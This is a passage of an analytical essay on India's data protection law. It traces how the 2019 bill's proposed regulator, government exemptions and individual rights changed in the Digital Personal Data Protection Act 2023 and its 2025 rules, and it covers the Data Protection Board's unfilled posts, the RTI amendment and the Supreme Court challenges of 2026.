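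The JPC instead recommended that the government's directions bind the DPA on all matters, including those unrelated to policy. Read literally, the recommendation would have let the government instruct the DPA on how to handle a complaint against a ministry. O'Brien and Mahua Moitra, both of the Trinamool Congress party, objected in their joint dissent that the change would affect the DPA's independence. Goyal and colleagues also opposed it, because the laws on the telecom, competition and securities regulators confine such directions to policy.

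This change probably harmed the regulator's independence more than the wider panel helped it, because even a well-chosen chairperson would have had to obey the directions.

### The subsidy database

Parsheera used a hypothetical case to show why the DPA's independence would matter. In it, someone finds an unencrypted database with the personal details of everyone who receives a public subsidy, and reports it to the department in charge and to the DPA.

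The department would probably have broken section 24, which required safeguards such as encryption and measures against unauthorised access. If the exposure compromised the confidentiality of the data, it would also count as a data breach. The department would then have to judge whether the breach was likely to harm the people in the database and, if so, notify the DPA. The DPA would decide whether the department had to tell those people.

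The DPA could warn the department, order it to stop breaking the law or temporarily suspend its processing. It could also seek a penalty of up to 15 crore (150 million) rupees, but it would have to file the complaint itself, and its adjudicating officers would decide the case. They would consider how serious the violation was, how much harm it caused and whether the department had acted intentionally or negligently.

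Parsheera doubted that the DPA would use its stronger powers. Publicity could embarrass the department and carry political risks for the regulator. Suspending the processing might also stop the subsidy payments, which would hurt the people whose data the department had exposed. She expected a warning or some suggested improvements, with penalties only in the most extreme cases.

Even a fully independent DPA would hesitate to interrupt welfare payments. Independence matters more for the decisions to publicise the breach and seek a penalty, since neither would stop the payments. The example is a prediction about a regulator that was never created. Parsheera supports it with evidence about who heads Indian regulators, but gives no cases in which those regulators treated the government leniently.

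In a second version of the example, the department has removed the names from the data, and the finder deliberately identifies the recipients. The finder could go to prison for up to three years, but only if the DPA complained to a court. The Supreme Court had struck down a similar restriction in the Aadhaar Act because it left affected individuals without a remedy, and Parsheera wanted the bill to let individuals complain too. This would help subsidy recipients whose identities had been exposed, but it would also let more people file complaints against security researchers, whom she and her co-authors had wanted to protect in 2018.

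Two of the JPC's recommendations would have changed the outcome of the first version. The department would have had to report every personal data breach to the DPA within 72 hours, whether or not harm was likely. This would have made it harder to keep an embarrassing leak quiet.

The second concerned criminal offences by government departments. The 2019 bill held the head of the department responsible, but the JPC wanted the head to run an internal enquiry and identify the person at fault. The committee feared that personal liability would slow down decisions in departments that handle a lot of data. Goyal and colleagues replied that the heads of those departments most needed a reason to take security seriously. Under the JPC's version, a head could also have had to investigate a failure that was partly their own.

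### Making the regulator accountable

Parsheera and her co-authors also wanted limits on the DPA itself. Like the 2018 draft, the bill required public consultation only for the DPA's codes of practice. The DPA would also use regulations to decide which small businesses were exempt from parts of the law and when a company had to assess the risks of its data processing, and Parsheera saw no reason to hold those regulations to a lower standard of consultation.

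In April the group expanded its 2018 proposals on how the DPA should make regulations. The DPA would consult twice, first on a paper about the problem and possible responses, then on a draft. Urgent regulations could skip these steps, but would lapse after six months unless the DPA had started a consultation by then. The group also wanted the Act to set a deadline for publishing the minutes and votes of the DPA's meetings, and again argued for a separate body to handle complaints.

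The JPC accepted part of this by requiring the government and the DPA to publish drafts of rules and regulations before making them, which Goyal and colleagues read as a duty to consult the public. The DPA would not have had to publish a cost-benefit analysis.

Parsheera was also uneasy about the "sandbox", a scheme under which the DPA could relax the rules on data collection, storage and purpose for companies testing artificial intelligence and other new technologies. A company could stay in it for up to three years. The DPA would first have to certify the company's privacy policy and then decide whether its project was innovative and in the public interest, terms the bill did not define. She thought the certification would take up much of the DPA's time and that the vague criteria gave it too much discretion.

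### Non-personal data

The JPC also wanted the law to cover non-personal data, such as weather records or health statistics that no longer identify any patient. The 2019 bill had already allowed the government to demand such data from any data fiduciary, to help it plan policy and target services. The committee argued that nobody could reliably separate personal from non-personal data, so one law and one regulator should deal with both.

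The committee has a point about anonymised data, since someone may later work out whom it describes. But Goyal and colleagues noted that much data, including military and geographical data, was never about individuals. They supported a single regulator but wanted a separate law for non-personal data, and thought stronger rules against re-identification would deal with the privacy risk. A government-appointed expert group under Kris Gopalakrishnan had recommended both a separate law and a separate regulator. Gaurav Gogoi, O'Brien and Moitra opposed the wider scope in their dissents. After withdrawing the 2019 bill, the government left non-personal data out of the DPDP Act.

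## The 2023 Act: exemptions with fewer conditions and a board in place of a regulator

The DPDP Act kept the government's power to exempt its own agencies but dropped the accompanying clause on safeguards. It also replaced the proposed DPA with a Data Protection Board, which decides cases and imposes penalties but cannot write regulations. Parsheera criticises both changes in her 2025 chapter. The text of the Act supports most of her criticism, though some provisions are better than she suggests and a few are worse.

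### Section 17

Section 17(2)(a) lets the central government exempt any "instrumentality of the State" from the entire Act by notification. The grounds for doing so, which include state security and public order, are much the same as in section 35 of the 2019 bill, but Parsheera considers the new provision worse for two reasons.

The 2019 bill allowed the government to set procedures, safeguards and oversight for an exempt agency, and the JPC wanted any such procedure to be fair and proportionate. The Act contains neither provision. The practical loss may be small, since the government would have written the safeguards for its own agencies, but a court could have checked whether an agency had followed a written procedure.

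She also objects that when an exempt agency gives personal data to the central government, the exemption covers the government's processing of that data for any purpose. For example, an intelligence agency could collect travel records while investigating a bomb plot and pass them to the tax department, which could then use them without being bound by any of the Act's duties.

Section 35 of the 2019 bill gave the government the option of exempting an agency from only part of the law and required it to record its reasons, while section 17(2)(a) of the Act exempts an agency from the whole Act and requires no reasons. But the government has to notify the exemption, which the Act defines as publishing it in the Official Gazette, so the public would know which agencies were exempt. The 2019 bill had not guaranteed that. Parliament has less of a role, because the government must lay its rules and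 some notifications before both houses, but not the notifications of these exemptions.

A separate exemption in section 17(1)(c) covers processing "in the interest of" preventing, investigating or prosecuting any offence or contravention of law. The duty to keep data secure still applies, but most other duties do not. Like its predecessor, the clause is not limited to the state, so the objection that Parsheera and her co-authors raised in 2020 about private cameras still applies.

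Section 17(5) is broader still. The government has five years in which to declare that any provision of the Act does not apply to a particular data fiduciary or class of them. Parsheera points out that the section doesn't specify grounds for using this power or limit how long an exemption can last. The government may want this power to give organisations time to adjust, though section 17(3) already lets it relieve startups and others of some duties. Because public bodies are data fiduciaries too, the government could also use section 17(5) to exempt a department whose work has nothing to do with security. Someone could still challenge an arbitrary exemption under the Constitution, but the Act would give the court few criteria for judging it.

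### What individuals lost and gained

The Act also gives people fewer rights than the 2019 bill. It leaves out the right to be forgotten and the right to portability, which lets people get their data from a company in a form they can take to a competitor. Unlike the laws of Brazil, South Africa and the European Union, the Act does not protect people from decisions made entirely by automated means.

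The narrower duty to give notice probably affects more people. The Act requires data fiduciaries to explain what they are collecting, and why, only when they ask for consent. Section 7 lists "certain legitimate uses" that need no consent, including state benefits, the state's functions under any law and many employment purposes. Parsheera notes that the rule limiting data to a specified purpose doesn't apply to these uses either. If a department takes someone's details from an existing government register to issue a benefit, the Act doesn't require it to tell them, though the final rules of 2025 do. They may still have no right to a summary of the data the department holds, because that right applies only against a data fiduciary they have given consent to.

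The Act also imposes duties on individuals, and anyone who makes a false or frivolous complaint can face a penalty of up to 10,000 rupees. Parsheera worries that this will deter people from using their rights. They also have less to gain from complaining, because all penalties go to the government and the Act provides no compensation. It also repeals section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which let people claim compensation from companies.

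Parsheera credits the Act with clearly improving the rules on data breaches. A data fiduciary must report every breach to the Board and to each person affected, whereas the 2019 bill let the DPA decide whether those people should know. Those affected can now decide for themselves whether to take precautions or leave the service. People may start to ignore the notices if they receive one for every trivial incident, but that seems a smaller problem than never hearing about a serious one.

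### The Data Protection Board

The government now makes many of the decisions that the DPA would have made. It decides which companies are significant data fiduciaries, which countries may not receive Indian data and when companies must delete the data of inactive users. Parsheera notes that the regulators in other BRICS countries can write regulations themselves.

She also objects that the Act does not require public consultation or a cost-benefit analysis for these decisions. This is only partly right, because section 40 requires the government to publish its rules in draft first, and the General Clauses Act then requires it to consider any objections. But these requirements do not apply to notifications, which the government uses to designate significant data fiduciaries, restrict transfers abroad and grant exemptions under section 17.

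The Board's members also have less secure positions than the DPA's would have had.

| | DPA (2019 bill) | Data Protection Board (DPDP Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Power to make regulations | Yes | No |
| Selection | Committee of three officials named in the bill | Left to government rules |
| Term | Up to five years, no reappointment | Two years, with reappointment possible |
| Work after leaving | No job with the government or a significant data fiduciary for two years | No job of any kind for one year, unless the government approves |

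The minister answered concerns about independence by saying that the Board would act independently, and section 28 requires it to "function as an independent body". The Act also supports the Board's independence by preventing the government from worsening members' terms of service after appointing them, a protection that Parsheera and her co-authors had asked for in 2020. It has no equivalent of section 86 of the 2019 bill, so the government has no general power to give the Board binding directions.

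Still, the short, renewable term is a serious weakness. A member who penalises a ministry may need the government's approval for another term within months. The Board also needs the government's permission to hire staff, and section 36 lets the government demand information from it.

Parsheera exaggerates when she writes that every successive draft weakened the regulator. She herself calls the JPC's selection panel marginally better than the 2019 bill's, and the Act better than the 2022 draft, which left even the members' qualifications to the government. Her objection to leaving the selection process to rules is stronger, because the Act doesn't specify who should recommend the members.

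### The final rules and an empty Board

Her chapter stops at the draft rules of January 2025. MeitY issued the final rules that November and brought the Act into force in stages. According to SFLC.in's *Initial Comments on the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), the provisions setting up the Board took effect immediately, and those on consent managers, the companies through which people can give and withdraw consent in one place, followed a year later. Most of the rest, including section 17 and the main duties of data fiduciaries, starts in May 2027. The government can grant exemptions under section 17(5) for five years from that date, until May 2032.

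The rules brought back the three officials whom Parsheera had criticised in 2020. The Cabinet Secretary chairs the committee that recommends the Board's chairperson, and its other members are the Secretaries for Legal Affairs and for Electronics and Information Technology and two experts, according to Storyboard18's *Cabinet Secretary to head Search panel for India's new data protection board*. The Secretary for Electronics and Information Technology chairs the panel for the Board's other members, which also includes the Secretary for Legal Affairs and two experts, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *Data Protection Board appointment modalities being readied*.

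Including experts is an improvement on the 2019 bill, but officials have a majority on the first panel and half the seats on the second. The official who chairs the second panel also runs the ministry responsible for Aadhaar, which will be one of the largest data fiduciaries under the Board's jurisdiction.

A year after the rules came out, neither panel's work had produced a Board. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, but an official said the ministry had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Chaudhary (2026) pointed out in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts had meanwhile begun referring people to the Board.

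The consent-manager provisions took effect anyway. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, noted that companies could apply to the Board for registration from 13 November, and IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported an official statement the next day that eligible companies could do so. Under the Act, a vacancy does not invalidate the Board's decisions, but a Board with no members cannot make any. The delay has done limited harm so far because most of the duties the Board will enforce have not started, but it will matter much more if it continues into May 2027.

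The vacancies also lend support to the best argument for a smaller regulator. In Carnegie India's *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law*, published two months after Parliament passed the Act, Anirudh Burman argued that a powerful regulator with little capacity was the wrong model for India. The DPA would have had to write regulations for almost the whole economy and supervise everyone from small companies to ministries. A government that could not fill five posts in a year would probably have struggled to staff it. Parsheera and her co-authors shared some of this concern, which is partly why they proposed a separate complaints body.

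But someone still has to decide how the law applies to different industries, and the Act gives that work to a ministry that processes data itself. The capacity argument supports giving the regulator fewer tasks, but it does not justify short renewable terms or selection by officials. Even a small board could have had a judge on its selection committee.

### The subsidy database under the Act

Parsheera's example of an exposed subsidy database was about the 2019 bill. She does not apply it to the DPDP Act, but under that Act the results would differ greatly between an ordinary department and an exempt agency.

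Suppose that after the Act's main duties take effect in May 2027, a researcher finds a welfare department's unencrypted list of subsidy recipients. The department has probably failed to take reasonable security safeguards under section 8(5). If the exposure amounts to a breach, the department must tell the Board and every recipient, even if it thinks the breach won't harm them. The maximum penalty for poor security is 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees, according to the government's Press Information Bureau, compared with 15 crore in the 2019 bill. Failing to report the breach could add a penalty of up to 200 crore.

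But the researcher may find it hard to start a case. The Board can act on a report from the department, a complaint from a person whose data is involved, a reference from the central or a state government, or a court's direction. It cannot open an inquiry on its own initiative, which the DPA could have done. If the department makes no report and the researcher is not on the list, the researcher would have to find a recipient willing to complain, who would first have to go through the department's own grievance process.

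If the Board imposed a penalty on a central government department, the money would go into the Consolidated Fund of India, which also pays for the department, so the embarrassment might matter more than the fine. The recipients would get no compensation, and they could not make the department delete their data, because section 17(4) exempts all state bodies from the duty to erase it.

Suppose an intelligence agency has a copy of the same list and the government has exempted it under section 17(2)(a). The Act does not require the agency to encrypt its copy or to tell anyone about a leak, and the Board cannot hear a complaint about one. If the agency gives the list to a central ministry, the ministry's use of that copy is exempt too. A recipient could still go to court and argue that the agency had violated her constitutional right to privacy, but she would first have to learn about the leak.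 The welfare department would still have all its duties for the original list.

### The right to information

The subsidy list also matters for transparency, because campaigners use such records to check whether benefits reach the right people. The Right to Information Act (RTI Act) of 2005 lets citizens request records from public authorities, with some exceptions. Under section 8(1)(j), an authority could withhold personal information that was unrelated to any public activity or interest, or whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. It could still release the information if the larger public interest justified doing so.

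Section 44(3) of the DPDP Act replaced that clause with "information which relates to personal information". Parsheera argues that this removed the balance between transparency and privacy and created a blanket exception that could cover anything about an identifiable person. The government replies that section 8(2) of the RTI Act still allows an authority to release exempt information when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm.

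The government is right that a balancing test survives, since section 44(3) changed only clause (j), so "blanket" is too strong a description of the RTI Act as a whole. But the amendment did more than remove a duplicate. Under the old clause, records about an official's public work could fall outside the exception altogether, and a citizen did not have to show that releasing them served the public interest. Now any record about an identifiable official falls within the exception, and the citizen has to rely on section 8(2), under which the authority "may" allow access but does not have to, which gives a cautious official an easy reason to refuse.

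The RTI amendment also covers more than the rest of the DPDP Act, which applies only to data in digital form. The amendment applies to paper files too, as the lawyer Prashant Bhushan argued before the Supreme Court, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to DPDP Act*. It took effect in November 2025, so authorities could refuse requests on the new privacy ground 18 months before they had to follow most of the Act's duties to protect people's data, including its rules on security and breaches.

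### The Supreme Court cases

Parsheera expected courts or Parliament to revisit the Act, and the first challenges came soon after the rules. The petitioners include the transparency campaigner Venkatesh Nayak, the National Campaign for People's Right to Information and The Reporters' Collective (Supreme Court Observer, *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2026). As well as the RTI amendment, the petitions challenge the selection of the Board's members and the government's power to demand information from data fiduciaries (Informist, *SC refers pleas vs data protection Act, Rules to larger bench*, 2026). Some petitioners also want the court to confirm that authorities must keep publishing beneficiary lists and social audit records, according to Metro Vaartha.

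On 16 February 2026 the court agreed to hear the petitions and referred them to a larger bench (Jain 2026, *'Some Creases To Be Ironed Out,' Supreme Court Refers Pleas*). It refused to suspend the provisions in the meantime. Rediff's *SC to hear pleas against Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they would not "thwart a regime introduced by Parliament" before hearing the case.

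Three judges heard arguments on the RTI amendment in August. Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether Parliament could prohibit the disclosure of all digital personal information or had to take a proportionate approach. Proportionality, which limited the state's power to intrude on privacy in Puttaswamy, could here limit its power to withhold information in the name of privacy. If the court requires proportionality, the outcome will depend largely on whether it considers section 8(2) an adequate safeguard.

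In October, 21 digital news publishers brought another challenge through their association. They object that the Act lacks the 2019 bill's exemption for journalism, so reporters might need consent from the people they investigate. They also object that section 36 lets the government demand information from any data fiduciary without a judge's approval or a proportionality requirement. Roy and Chatterjee reported in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* that the court again refused an immediate stay but asked the government to respond. The court listed the case for 17 November alongside the earlier petitions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

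Once section 17(5) takes effect, the government could use it to exempt the publishers without waiting for a judgment. But newspapers would then depend for protection on a notification from the government they report on, and the exemption would last only for the period the government chose.
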